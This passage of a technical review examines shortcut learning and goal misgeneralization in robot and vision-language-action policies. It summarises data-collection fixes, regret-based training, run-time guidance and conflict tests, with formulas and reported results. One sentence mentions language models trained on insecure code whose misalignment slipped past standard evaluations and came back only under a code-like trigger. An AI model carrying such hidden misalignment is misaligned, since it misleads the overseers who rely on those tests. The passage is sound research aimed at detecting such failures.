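Features that happen to vary with the goal because of how people collected the data need the most attention. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot episodes from many separate collections. They divided what a robot observes into task-relevant factors, such as the instruction and the target object's position, which causally influence the right action, and task-irrelevant factors, such as the camera's viewpoint and the background.

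In this pool, both kinds of factor change together from one collection to the next. Only 165 of its 182,158 tasks appear in more than one collection, and the images from different collections barely overlap. The researchers asked three policies trained on the pool to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, which is a task from a different collection.

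The intended cue can also contain incidental features, such as the scenery in a goal image. *Attacca* (Seo and Yoon, 2026) studies this in the video game Minecraft, where a policy receives a picture with the target object marked. Earlier policies, including ROCKET-2, trained on pictures taken from the same recording they were learning to imitate. This creates goal aliasing, because "go to the marked object" and "move until the view matches the picture" produce much the same behaviour. Seo and Yoon instead took each picture from a recording of another game world, so the picture and the imitated recording had only the type of target in common.

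They then gave ROCKET-2 a picture of a diamond taken from far away. The agent approached the diamond, backed away from it, and stopped where its view matched the picture. Success rates over 100 episodes per condition fit the same explanation:

| Policy | Picture from the same world, close up | Same world, far away | Different world |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET-2 | 75% | 24% | 30% |
| Attacca | 89% | 89% | 81% |

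Both policies trained on the same recordings, but Attacca also learned to predict where the target was in view and which stage of the task it had reached, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures. A closer comparison uses a simpler version of Attacca that didn't predict the stage and didn't use its predictions of the target's location to choose actions. It completed three multi-step tasks in 50%, 12% and 18% of episodes, compared with 8%, 6% and 4% for ROCKET-2. This version still had extra training in locating the target, so the pictures may account for only part of the gain.

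### Varying features independently of the goal

Variation helps only if it weakens the link between the incidental feature and the goal. To measure that link, Xing and colleagues treat a dataset as an equal mixture of two sub-datasets, such as recordings from two laboratories. Let $u$ be a relevant factor and $v$ an irrelevant one, and suppose that the two are independent within each sub-dataset. The correlation in the combined data is

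$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u;v)}{H(u) + H(v)},$$

which is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

If the sub-datasets have no values of $u$ or $v$ in common, either factor reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from. This is one bit of information, so $I(u;v) = 1$. The entropy of each factor is its average entropy within the sub-datasets plus that same bit. Substituting these gives

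$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}, \qquad C = H(u_1) + H(u_2) + H(v_1) + H(v_2),$$

where the subscripts refer to the two sub-datasets. With one instruction and one wall colour per kitchen, $C = 0$ and the correlation is 1.

Suppose the trainers now use four equally common instructions in the white kitchen and four different ones in the blue kitchen. This raises $C$ to 4 and lowers the correlation to 0.5. Painting each kitchen in four shades of its own colour, while keeping one instruction per kitchen, has the same effect on the formula. In both cases $I(u;v)$ remains one bit, and the measure falls only because the denominator grows. But adding instructions is more useful than adding shades, because the robot then has to use the words to identify its errand, whereas with four shades the walls still determine it completely.

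Overlap between the sub-datasets reduces the shared information itself. Let $C_{\text{int}}$ be the total probability of the values that occur in both sub-datasets, added up over both factors and both sub-datasets. It ranges from 0, when they share nothing, to 4, when they share every value. Xing and colleagues' second result can be written as

$$\bar{I}(u,v) \le \frac{4 - C_{\text{int}}}{C + 4 - C_{\text{int}}}.$$

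The proof works only if each shared value is equally common in both sub-datasets, a condition that the paper does not state. Suppose "cup" and white walls each make up 90% of one sub-dataset and 10% of the other, and the rest is "plate" and blue walls. The sub-datasets share every value, so the bound is zero. But 82% of the combined episodes still pair "cup" with white or "plate" with blue, and the true correlation is about 0.32. So a few plate errands in the white kitchen are not enough to make the word and the walls independent.

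### Experiments with camera angles

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves a bowl from one of ten starting positions to a plate. Each position had its own instruction. They split the positions into two groups and paired each group with a different range of camera angles, then swapped the ranges.

When the two ranges were narrow and far apart, the policies never succeeded on the swapped combinations and tended to do the task that matched the camera angle. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together eventually raised the success rate above zero for all three types of policy. Adding positions to each group helped the two types that received instructions, but not the one that worked from images alone. The policies stopped following the camera angle before they learned to do the right task, so a builder who records only the success rate could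 miss an early improvement.

More variety can also make generalization worse. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving every task its own viewpoint, one policy's success rate on new combinations fell to zero. With two viewpoints and five tasks for each, knowing the viewpoint leaves $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of uncertainty about the task, whereas with ten it leaves no uncertainty.

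They also trained a real robot arm controlled by π0 to move one object when filmed from the left and another when filmed from the right. Both objects were on the table each time. People watched the test videos and gave each trial a shortcut score of 1 if the arm clearly followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 otherwise.

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with viewpoints swapped |
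|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Added: a third object, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| Added: generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The result for the third object is surprising, because the new demonstrations do not rule out the viewpoint rule. They all fit a rule of moving the third object when the instruction names it and otherwise going by the viewpoint. If the third object makes up half of each sub-dataset, the correlation between object and viewpoint falls only from 1 to 0.4. The extra data must therefore have changed which rule training selected, plausibly because once the arm has to use the instruction for one object, using it for every object is simpler than keeping an exception. The experiment had no control with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original objects, so part of the gain could come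 from having more data.

### Why an isolated dataset can do harm

The formula for sub-datasets that share nothing extends to any number $m$ of equal size. If $h$ is the average entropy of a factor within a sub-dataset, then

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{\log_2 m}{h + \log_2 m}.$$

With $h = 1$ bit, the correlation is 0.50 for two sub-datasets, 0.67 for four and 0.83 for 27, the number in the Open X-Embodiment selection that Xing and colleagues analysed. Each new dataset that shares nothing with the others adds another scene that identifies that dataset's tasks. Xing and colleagues conclude that adding such data can reduce generalization, but they did not test this directly. Their closest test was the experiment with ten viewpoints.

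They also point out that the developers of some successful robot policies used only a filtered part of the pool or largely avoided it. This is weak support, since those developers also changed much else. Still, a builder who wants to add a dataset from a new kitchen can reduce the risk with little extra work by recording some of the old errands there too.

The recording schedule can create correlations within a single dataset. In one dataset from Berkeley, the background changed over time as people moved around, and the robot's task changed too, so the background came to predict the task. Trainers create the same kind of dataset when they record all the cup errands in the morning and all the plate errands in the afternoon. In another dataset, the lighting changed occasionally but not in step with the tasks, and Xing and colleagues judge that it caused no such problem.

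The safest procedure is to set up the scene first and then choose the instruction at random. The choice is then independent of the walls, the light and everything else in the scene, including features that nobody has thought to list. This requires every scene to contain the objects for every instruction. It also can't remove differences that arise after the choice, such as a trainer speaking more slowly when asking for plates.

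### How many values each feature needs

Two wall colours may be too few even if the builder mixes them well. The clearest evidence comes from an image task with no agent, in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (del Río, Florea and colleagues, 2025). Each image showed three to ten cubes, cylinders and spheres. A network received the image and had to fill in the missing words in a text description of it. During training, cubes and cylinders appeared only in certain colours, while spheres appeared in all of them. The researchers then tested the network on cubes and cylinders in the other colours.

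They kept the training set at 75,000 images and varied the number of colours. The paper's supplementary tables give the accuracy at naming the shape:

| Colours in training | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.6% |
| 27 | 96.9% | 1.5% |
| 64 | 96.9% | 48.5% |
| 125 | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| 216 | 96.3% | 90.0% |

Random guessing among three shapes would be right a third of the time. The network with eight colours did far worse than that, so it was using the colour to identify the shape rather than just guessing when it saw new combinations.

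With eight colours, using more images did not improve accuracy on new combinations, which was 2.1% with an eighth of the images and 0.6% with all of them. With 216 colours, a quarter of the images was enough to reach 81.0%. This agrees with the compression account of simplicity bias, under which more data of the same kind cannot favour one rule over another that fits equally well.

Increasing the number of colours did not rule out memorization either. The training images still excluded some combinations of colour and shape, so a network could in principle have memorized which shapes went with which colours. But the pairings for 216 colours are harder to memorize than those for eight, while the rule for recognizing a cube stays the same. The colours were also evenly spaced shades, so adding more made them more alike. Part of the effect may come from similar shades being hard to tell apart,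 in which case 216 unrelated wallpapers might not work the same way.

Results barely changed between 8 and 27 wall colours, so a builder who tested only that range could wrongly conclude that variety doesn't work. The number needed will differ for other tasks, so it is better to try a few widely spaced numbers than to add values one at a time.

Other ways of varying colour worked only when there were many colours. Randomly shifting the hue of whole images raised accuracy on new combinations from 48.5% to as much as 63.8% with 64 colours, but had no useful effect with eight. Limiting each image to three colours raised accuracy to 63.3% with 64 colours, but also didn't help with eight. This limit also reduced the accuracy of naming the colour in new combinations from 73.0% to 58.7%, which would matter if some instructions referred to colour.

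### How often disambiguating contexts must appear

Even when the data contains disambiguating contexts, they may be too rare to change what training selects. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, give an example with a robot that pulls a book from a shelf. If another book lies on top, the robot has to pull vertically so that the upper book doesn't fall. Otherwise it can pull horizontally. They recorded 120 demonstrations:

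| Background | Book alone, horizontal pull | Book on top, vertical pull |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 20 |
| Dark | 0 | 40 |

Here the background cues a movement instead of a goal, but the problem has the same form. A sixth of the demonstrations showed a vertical pull against a white background, which contradicts the rule "white means pull horizontally". The trained robot still often followed that rule and succeeded in only 44% of tests against a white background.

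CUPID looks for the demonstrations responsible for such failures. It runs the trained policy, scores each attempt as $+1$ or $-1$, and estimates how much each demonstration influenced the actions in that attempt. Demonstrations that mostly supported failed attempts get low scores, and the builder removes them. After the researchers removed half of the demonstrations this way, a retrained robot succeeded in 21 of 25 tests (84%) instead of 11.

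The method needed tests in which the wrong rule failed, though it did not need labels for the background. If every test had used a single book against a white background, pulling horizontally would have worked, and the misleading demonstrations would have scored well. A simpler method based on visual differences between successes and failures seems to have attributed the failures to the book on top, because that book was present when the robot failed.

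In an older experiment, less disambiguating data was enough. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin normally lies at the far end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained on such levels went to the end even when the coin was somewhere else. The researchers prevented this by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues recount, but did not try smaller percentages.

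The share of training levels that must separate the intended goal from the unintended one depends on the task. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner mazes, a mouse with ordinary training kept pursuing the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In mazes where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough. A builder can't assume that either percentage applies to robots.

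### Training on the worst case

A wrong binding that fails completely in 0.1% of contexts and works perfectly in the rest gets an average reward of 0.999 out of 1, so ordinary training may keep it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on *regret* instead, which is the gap between the best possible return and the return the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

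Here $\theta$ is a level, as before. The average regret of the wrong binding is only 0.001, but its regret in the contexts where it fails is 1. *Minimax expected regret* looks for the policy whose regret is smallest under the distribution of levels that is worst for it:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\left[G(\pi;\theta)\right].$$

An adversary, usually another program, chooses the distribution $\Lambda$. It can put all the probability on the levels where the binding fails, however rare they were originally.

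Under their second theorem, if training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of this objective, the policy falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best possible return in deployment, for any distribution over the same levels. The theorem assumes that the policy can observe the level, so some policy acts optimally in every level and has zero regret in each. The best worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this rules out the wrong binding in the example, because its worst-case regret is 1.

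An adversary that looked for low returns would not work as well, because it could fill the training with mazes in which walls block the way to the cheese. No policy can do well in those mazes or learn anything from them. Regret is zero there, so an adversary that looks for high regret avoids them.

### What the maze experiments found

The researchers tested two practical adversaries. One stores levels in which the mouse seems to have high regret and repeatedly trains the mouse on them. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels. Each adversary used one of two estimates of the best possible return. The realistic estimate is the highest return the mouse has achieved in that level, and the idealized one is the exact value, computed by a program that solves the maze.

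In the corner mazes, every combination of adversary and estimate led the mouse to pursue the cheese when 1% of the original levels had the cheese outside the corner, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact answers did well in all three sets of tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

The methods were less effective in other cases. When disambiguating levels were too rare, the weaker adversaries seldom found any to store. An adversary that could only replay levels could not help when no such levels existed. ACCEL could solve this problem only if its random changes could move the cheese away from the corner, so someone still has to decide which features the adversary may vary.

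The realistic estimate also failed in a more complex task, where ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The mouse had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and most training levels had few keys and many chests. The mouse learned to value keys too much. In the rare levels with many keys and few chests, it seldom achieved a high return by chance, so the highest recorded return was below what was possible and the estimate understated the regret.

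The mouse always has the same goal, so these experiments are more relevant to goal aliasing than to a robot that must choose between errands. The theorem covers both cases if the level includes the instruction, since a robot that chooses its errand by wall color has high regret when it is told "cup" in the blue kitchen. But the robot's builder needs a simulator that can produce that combination and a reward that is correct in it. If the reward is wrong in some rare context, the adversary may select that context because the robot's correct behavior there counts as high regret.

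### Features that nobody varied

Diverse training data cannot rule out every unintended binding. Shah and colleagues point out that some features stay fixed throughout training, so varying the others, however widely, does not show how the system will respond when the fixed ones change. For instance, all training takes place before deployment. Choosing instructions at random does not help with such features, because it can only break a correlation with something that varies.

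Training a model to rely less on one unintended cue can also make it rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a set of car pictures in which the background and a nearby object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. Both cues were misleading in only 0.25% of the training images. The paper reports that many methods designed to reduce reliance on one cue increased reliance on the other.

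They found a natural example in ImageNet, where many pictures of cardboard boxes carry a watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image reduced a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but improved its recognition of boxes by 40 percentage points. The gain on boxes was 52 points for a network trained on artistically restyled images, a technique meant to reduce reliance on texture. The evidence from this comparison is mixed, because the 12-point difference amounts to only six of ImageNet's 50 test images of boxes, and the network trained on restyled images lost less accuracy overall.

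In the kitchen example, when the word, walls and light always agree, gradient descent from zero gives each a weight of one third. If the robot is then asked for the cup in the white kitchen at night, it computes $\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$ and correctly brings the cup. If the trainers instead vary the walls independently but still ask for the cup only by day and the plate only at night, the weight on the walls falls to zero and the weights on the word and the light rise to one half each. The same request now gives $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0$, so the robot has no preference between the cup and the plate. Varying only the walls has made the robot worse on a request it used to get right, so the trainers need to vary the light as well.

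## Correcting the binding when the data cannot be changed

Builders who inherit a dataset or a finished model can still change the training objective, the inputs that each component receives, or how the model chooses actions at run time. The data still does not distinguish the word rule from the wall rule, because both produce the same behaviour in training. A method that favours the word rule must therefore add an assumption, such as that the sentence should set the goal. Inoculation prompting also relies on something beyond the data, namely what the added sentence already means to the model.

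*APT* (2026) proves a version of this limit for robot data in which the scene almost determines the instruction. Suppose that at most $\epsilon$ bits of uncertainty about the instruction remain once the scene is known. If $\mathcal{L}_{VLA}$ is the lowest possible loss for a policy that receives both image and instruction, and $\mathcal{L}_{VA}$ the lowest for one that receives only the image, then

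$$\mathcal{L}_{VLA} \le \mathcal{L}_{VA} \le \mathcal{L}_{VLA} + \epsilon.$$

In the earlier example with one instruction used 95% of the time, ignoring the instruction therefore loses at most 0.29 bits. *APT* adds that training drifts towards the image-only policy because it is simpler. This claim relies on simplicity bias and is not part of the proof.

### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

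Somebody who watches a robot carry a cup out of the kitchen can guess that its instruction was "fetch the cup". *LangForce* builds a training objective on this idea. Its assumption is that a good action makes the instruction easier to guess than the scene alone does. For a scene $v$, an instruction $\ell$ and an action $a$, the quantity to increase is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\log_2 \frac{p(\ell \mid v, a)}{p(\ell \mid v)}.$$

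The ratio measures how much the action raises the probability of the instruction. By Bayes' rule, the instruction raises the probability of the action by the same factor.

If 95% of the errands in a kitchen are for the plate, and the object the robot brings fully reveals the instruction, a plate errand scores $\log_2(1/0.95) \approx 0.07$ bits and a cup errand scores $\log_2(1/0.05) \approx 4.3$ bits. The objective therefore puts most of its weight on the few episodes that distinguish following the instruction from following the surroundings. If every errand in that kitchen is for the plate, the score is zero whatever the robot does, so the objective cannot reward following the instruction.

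When the instruction is almost fully predictable, then, the ratio can only magnify rare exceptions. Any further help has to come from the network's design. *LangForce* inserts 64 learned tokens, called queries, between the vision-language model and the part that generates actions, and only the activations at these tokens reach the action generator. A token in this kind of model can draw only on the tokens before it, so the order of the input determines what the queries can use:

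- In the vision-only branch, the order is image, queries, instruction.
- In the full branch, the order is image, instruction, queries.

Both branches learn to reproduce the demonstrated actions, but the vision-only branch's action loss updates only the action generator. This is meant to keep the shared vision-language model from learning the shortcut. At run time, the robot uses only the full branch.

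The term used in training differs from the formula. It replaces $p(\ell \mid v, a)$ with the probability of the instruction given the image and the vision-only queries. Those queries depend only on the image, so adding them would not improve an ideal predictor's estimate. It is therefore unclear whether the trained term rewards actions that reveal the instruction.

On SimplerEnv, the full method raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%. Results for partial versions show where the gain came from:

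| Version | Success on SimplerEnv |
|---|---|
| Original architecture | 55.2% |
| With queries | 57.5% |
| With queries and two branches, no ratio term | 61.3% |
| Full method | 66.5% |

More than half of the improvement came without the ratio term, and tripling that term's weight lowered success to 61.6%. SimplerEnv tests robots in scenes that look new, not in familiar scenes with a conflicting instruction, so the gain doesn't directly measure whether the binding was corrected.

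A test with a real arm gives better evidence of whether the robot uses the words of its instruction. The training scenes contained several coloured blocks at once, so the robot could not infer the instruction from the scene alone. When asked for a red block, a colour absent from the training demonstrations, the arm succeeded in 9 of 30 trials with the method, compared with 2 of 30 with the original architecture. The training data already separated the instruction from the scene, and the method helped the robot use that distinction. *LangForce* recommends collecting ambiguous scenes as the more fundamental solution.

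### Amplifying the instruction at run time

Counterfactual action guidance, from *When Vision Overrides Language*, leaves the trained policy as it is. At each step, the robot computes one action with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

The assumption is that the instruction already shifts the action in the right direction, but not far enough.

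Suppose the plate in the blue kitchen is 10 cm to the right of the gripper (+10) and the cup is 10 cm to the left (−10). The policy moves to +10 without an instruction and to +4 when told to fetch the cup.

| $\omega$ | Calculation | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 + 1 \times (4 - 10)$ | +4 |
| 1.5 | $10 + 1.5 \times (4 - 10)$ | +1 |
| 3 | $10 + 3 \times (4 - 10)$ | −8 |
| 4 | $10 + 4 \times (4 - 10)$ | −14 |

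A scale of 3 brings the gripper close to the cup, and a scale of 4 moves it past the cup. If the instruction had no effect on the policy's movement, every scale would give +10. Guidance can also make a nearly correct movement worse. If the policy moves to +11 when told to fetch the plate, a scale of 3 increases the error from 1 cm to 3 cm.

The researchers used a scale of 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more on the scene. They obtained $a_{\text{uncond}}$ either by giving the same policy a blank instruction or by training a separate policy on images alone. The separate policy worked better. These are its average results on LIBERO-CF, where the instruction asks for something other than the scene's training task:

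| Model | Instructed task, no guidance | Instructed task, guided | Training task, no guidance | Training task, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 2.1% | 78.6% | 41.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 10.4% | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 21.7% | 60.9% | 36.2% |

With a blank instruction instead, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 16.8% of trials. Guidance was better at stopping the wrong task than at producing the right one. Even with the separate policy, π0.5 did the training task more often than the instructed one, and in at least 42% of trials it completed neither.

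Image generators usually get their unconditional branch by blanking the prompt at random during training. When π0.5 was trained this way and then guided, it completed the instructed task in only 3.7% of trials on the CF-Spatial suite, compared with 24.4% for the ordinary policy without guidance. This is probably because blanking the instruction trains the policy to act on the scene alone.

A few new demonstrations helped more than guidance did. On four real-robot tasks with no demonstrations, guidance raised successes from 3 to 8 out of 40. Two demonstrations of each task raised the unguided robot's successes to 22, and adding guidance raised them to 30. Guidance increased the time to compute a batch of actions from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the separate policy roughly doubled the memory needed.

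*Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested the blank-instruction version again and found a larger loss of performance, with π0.5's success on the original LIBERO tasks falling from 96.7% to 87.7%. The study also shows how the assumption can fail. In π0.5, an object's name helps the model find the object in the image, but it also draws the arm toward the place where that object stood in training. Guidance amplifies both effects. When the researchers swapped the alphabet soup with the butter, guidance reduced correct reaches for the soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the other attempts went to the butter, which was now in the soup's old place.

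The alternative estimates the two effects separately by blocking parts of the network's attention, then amplifies the first and subtracts the second. In LIBERO's Object suite with the objects moved, this raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell only to 95.2%. The method assumes that the model can find the named object. The model apparently couldn't find the barbecue sauce, and neither correction helped in that case.

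### Withholding an input

If images lead a policy to ignore language, part of its training can omit them. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, cut 9,560 robot demonstrations into short movements and paired each with a description such as "lower the object downward". A vision-language model proposed 56,899 segments, and human annotators kept 33,116 of them. A policy first learned to produce the movements from the descriptions and the robot's own position, without images, and then went through ordinary training on the final tasks.

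For comparison, they pretrained the same model on the same segments with the images restored:

| Pretraining | MetaWorld (simulated) | LIBERO (simulated) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 92.9% | 38.3% |
| With images | 79.8% | 94.4% | 48.3% |
| Without images | 83.0% | 95.3% | 81.7% |
| Both kinds mixed | 87.5% | 95.8% | 83.3% |

The difference on the real robot is large, although it rests on 60 trials per policy. The method depends on the link between words and movements surviving later training with images. The results support this only where the later data also requires the words. In the real-robot tasks, the starting scene was the same for every target, so the policy had to use the instruction to choose a button, shelf position or grid cell. The experiment doesn't show that the link would survive training in kitchens where the walls always predict the errand. The movements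 needed to "fetch the cup" also depend on where the cup is, so the robot can learn them only with images.

In other systems, the instruction is the input to withhold. A *world model* predicts what will happen after an action, and a planner uses the predictions to choose actions that reach the goal. Wang, Wei and Ling (2026), in *Grounding Spatial Relations in a Compact World Model*, trained such a model on simulated blocks with instructions like "move the red block to the left of the blue block". The positions it predicted showed the correct relation 90% of the time with the instruction and 27% without it, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model had learned to copy the relation from the instruction. When the instruction was false, its predictions matched the instruction in 94.5% of cases and the true scene in 2.3%.

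They then gave the goal only to the planner and trained the model to locate the blocks. Accuracy was 88% with or without the goal. This approach assumes that predicting an action's effects doesn't require knowing the goal, which is true of blocks and most physical systems. Withholding the goal from the model is a firmer correction than a new objective, because a component can't depend on an input it never receives, directly or through other inputs. The benefit for control was smaller. The planner succeeded in 29% of trials, up from 14% when the model received the goal, but a simpler model with no goal input and no training on block positions reached 30%. It was also a toy task, and accuracy fell to 42% when every distractor duplicated one of the named blocks.

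A robot needs its camera images, but its builder can try to remove selected information from them. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) start with a list of visual changes that they assume never alter the task, such as changes of viewpoint, background or image quality. They train an encoder to give the same output before and after each change, then use the encoder to supervise the policy. In a test that swapped the camera angles paired with two groups of tasks, success rose from 0% to 58%, and a score for how much the policy followed the viewpoint fell from 0.73 to 0.05.

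This method adds altered copies of outside robot data, so it only partly fits the case where the data cannot be changed. But the copies alone were not enough. On LIBERO scenes with changed cameras, lighting, backgrounds or image noise, the method averaged 69.1%, compared with 38.2% for a policy with the same architecture and altered data but ordinary training. Those test changes closely resemble the ones on the list. Adding a change that matters to some task, such as a coloured tag that marks the right cup, to the list would be harmful.

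### Keeping several bindings and asking a person

The methods so far rely on a guess about which binding the designer intended. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes finding several rules that fit the data, then asking which one is intended. In its example, a classifier is trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. One rule classifies by the animal and another by the background, and a single labelled picture of a cow in a desert is enough to choose between them.

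One method uses a network with several output layers, called heads, on top of shared features. Each head learns to fit the labelled training data. Training also reduces the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on unlabelled inputs from the setting where the system will work. The system then requests labels for the inputs on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that predicts the most of those labels correctly.

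Maximizing disagreement wouldn't work, because a head could give the opposite of another head's answer while using the same feature. In the kitchen example, with two words and two wall colours, four rules fit the original two contexts. If the unlabelled inputs contain all four combinations equally often, the word rule and the wall rule give statistically independent answers, and they are the only pair of the four rules that does. But if the unlabelled inputs contain only the two new combinations, these two rules always give opposite answers. Their mutual information is then one bit, the maximum, so training penalizes the pair that the builder needs. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that methods of this family are highly sensitive to the data distribution.

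On image and text tasks where an unintended feature predicted every training label, Lee and colleagues' method did better with four labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. Each training step took about twice as long as usual. The method was tested on classifiers. An agent's heads can differ in how they make it move as well as in what they make it pursue, so its builder would have to compare the objects the agent goes for under each head, not its raw actions.

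Asking a person takes little effort when the candidates are few, the unlabelled contexts already exist, and the person can recognize the right goal at a glance. Somebody shown a photograph of the blue kitchen and the words "fetch the cup" can answer without demonstrating anything. If each question rules out half of the candidates, ten questions are enough for a thousand. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) applies this to systems that combine a neural network with logical rules. Its method keeps every interpretation of the network's outputs that fits the data and requests a label for the example that would eliminate the most. The paper's estimates suggest that choosing examples at random needs more labels in proportion to how rare the disagreements are, so roughly fifty times as many if the candidates differ on one example in fifty. The paper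 gives no worst-case guarantee for its strategy.

Asking becomes expensive when the right rule could have an exception anywhere. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) uses a standard measure of this, the *disagreement coefficient*:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{r > \varepsilon} \frac{\Pr(\text{rules with error at most } r \text{ disagree})}{r}.$$

The numerator is the share of inputs on which at least two such rules give different answers. Suppose the right rule is "bring the cup if the room is brighter than some level". Rules that are wrong on at most 1% of inputs differ only near that level, on about 2% of inputs, so the coefficient is about 2. Now suppose the rule could have an exception in any of 1,000 equally common contexts. A rule that is wrong in a single context is wrong on only 0.1% of inputs, but in every context some of these rules disagree, so the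 coefficient is 1,000. A person would then have to check nearly every context.

The set of candidates can also miss the intended binding, and asking about disagreements may not reveal this. Suppose the lights vary as well, and the two heads learn the wall rule and the light rule. They disagree about the cup in the white kitchen at night. The right answer is the cup, so the system picks the wall rule. In the blue kitchen at night, both heads bring the plate whatever the word is. Because they agree, the system never asks about that kitchen and never gets the answer that would show both are wrong. A builder can guard against this by adding heads and by also asking about some contexts chosen at random. If no head answers those questions correctly, the set has missed the intended binding.

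### Comparing the four methods

| Method | Assumption | Cost | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding revealing actions | A good action makes the instruction easier to guess | Retraining with a second branch | 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, with 5.2 points from the reward term |
| Amplifying the instruction | The instruction already shifts actions the right way | About 1.6 times the computing time per action, or 1.7 times and a second policy | 13.2% to 21.7% on LIBERO-CF for π0.5 |
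| Withholding an input | What the system learns without the input carries over, or the component doesn't need it | Preparing 33,000 short episodes, or redesigning the model | 48.3% to 81.7% on a real robot; 27% to 88% accuracy without the goal |
| Keeping several bindings and asking | One candidate is the intended binding, and a person can recognize its answers | About twice the training time per step, unlabelled contexts and a few labels | Four labels did better than 128 used for fine-tuning |

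The effects come from different tasks, so the methods can't be ranked by effect size. Asking is the only method that obtains new information about what the designer wants, so it is the best choice when a person can answer and the system can still be retrained. For a finished robot policy, guidance is the easiest to try. It assumes that the instruction affects the policy's actions, which is easy to check beforehand by giving the policy two different instructions in the same scene and comparing the actions. If the actions are identical, no guidance scale will help.

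## Testing which binding a trained system has learned

Builders usually test a trained system on held-out contexts, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. A high score rules out any binding that often fails in such contexts, but it cannot separate the bindings that succeed in all of them. If two bindings give different goals in a share $q$ of the held-out contexts, their expected scores differ by at most $q$. In the kitchen example, every held-out episode pairs "cup" with white walls or "plate" with blue ones, so $q$ is zero, and the word rule and the wall rule have the same expected score however many episodes are run. The language models trained on a mixture of chat and insecure code passed the standard questions for much the same reason, since those questions lacked the code-like format that brought the misalignment back.

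### A procedure for conflict tests

A builder who has a list of incidental features can test them as follows:

1. Make sure that every test scene allows several goals. In a kitchen with only a cup, no binding can lead the robot to bring a plate.
2. Remove the intended cue and record what the system does.
3. Restore the cue and start from a context in which every incidental feature agrees with it. Change one feature so that it points to another goal, and do this for each feature in turn.
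4. Change the features in pairs, and then all together.
5. In every trial, record which goal the system pursued and, separately, whether it achieved that goal.
6. Repeat the trials from different starting positions, and repeat the whole test on copies trained with different seeds.

In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues build step 1 into a simulated benchmark for robot arms. They add objects until each scene allows several of the tasks in the training data, so the robot has to use the instruction to choose between them.

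Removing the cue tests whether the rest of the context is enough to trigger a goal, and the result can depend on the tasks. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave five vision-language-action models an empty instruction. With that instruction, the small model SmolVLA never succeeded on LIBERO's Object suite. But a version trained on MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks, succeeded in 82% of the easy ones without an instruction and 85% with one. As with π0, SmolVLA may have failed on LIBERO only because the blank instruction disrupted it.

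Testing single features before pairs follows the practice for conventional software. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, reports that most software failures depend on one or two input values. In a NASA database application, 67% of the failures took only one value to trigger, and 93% took at most two.

Trained networks may not follow this pattern, because they can add up many weak influences. Suppose a robot gives the word a weight of 0.4 and each of six incidental features a weight of 0.1, counts anything that favors the plate as negative, and brings the cup if the total is positive. When told "cup", it scores 0.8 if one feature conflicts with the word and 0.6 if two do, so it passes both tests. If all six conflict, the score is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, and it brings the plate. Only the last part of step 4 exposes this binding. The other parts are still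 needed, because a robot that goes wrong only in a blue kitchen by day would pass the last part, where the kitchen is blue but it is night.

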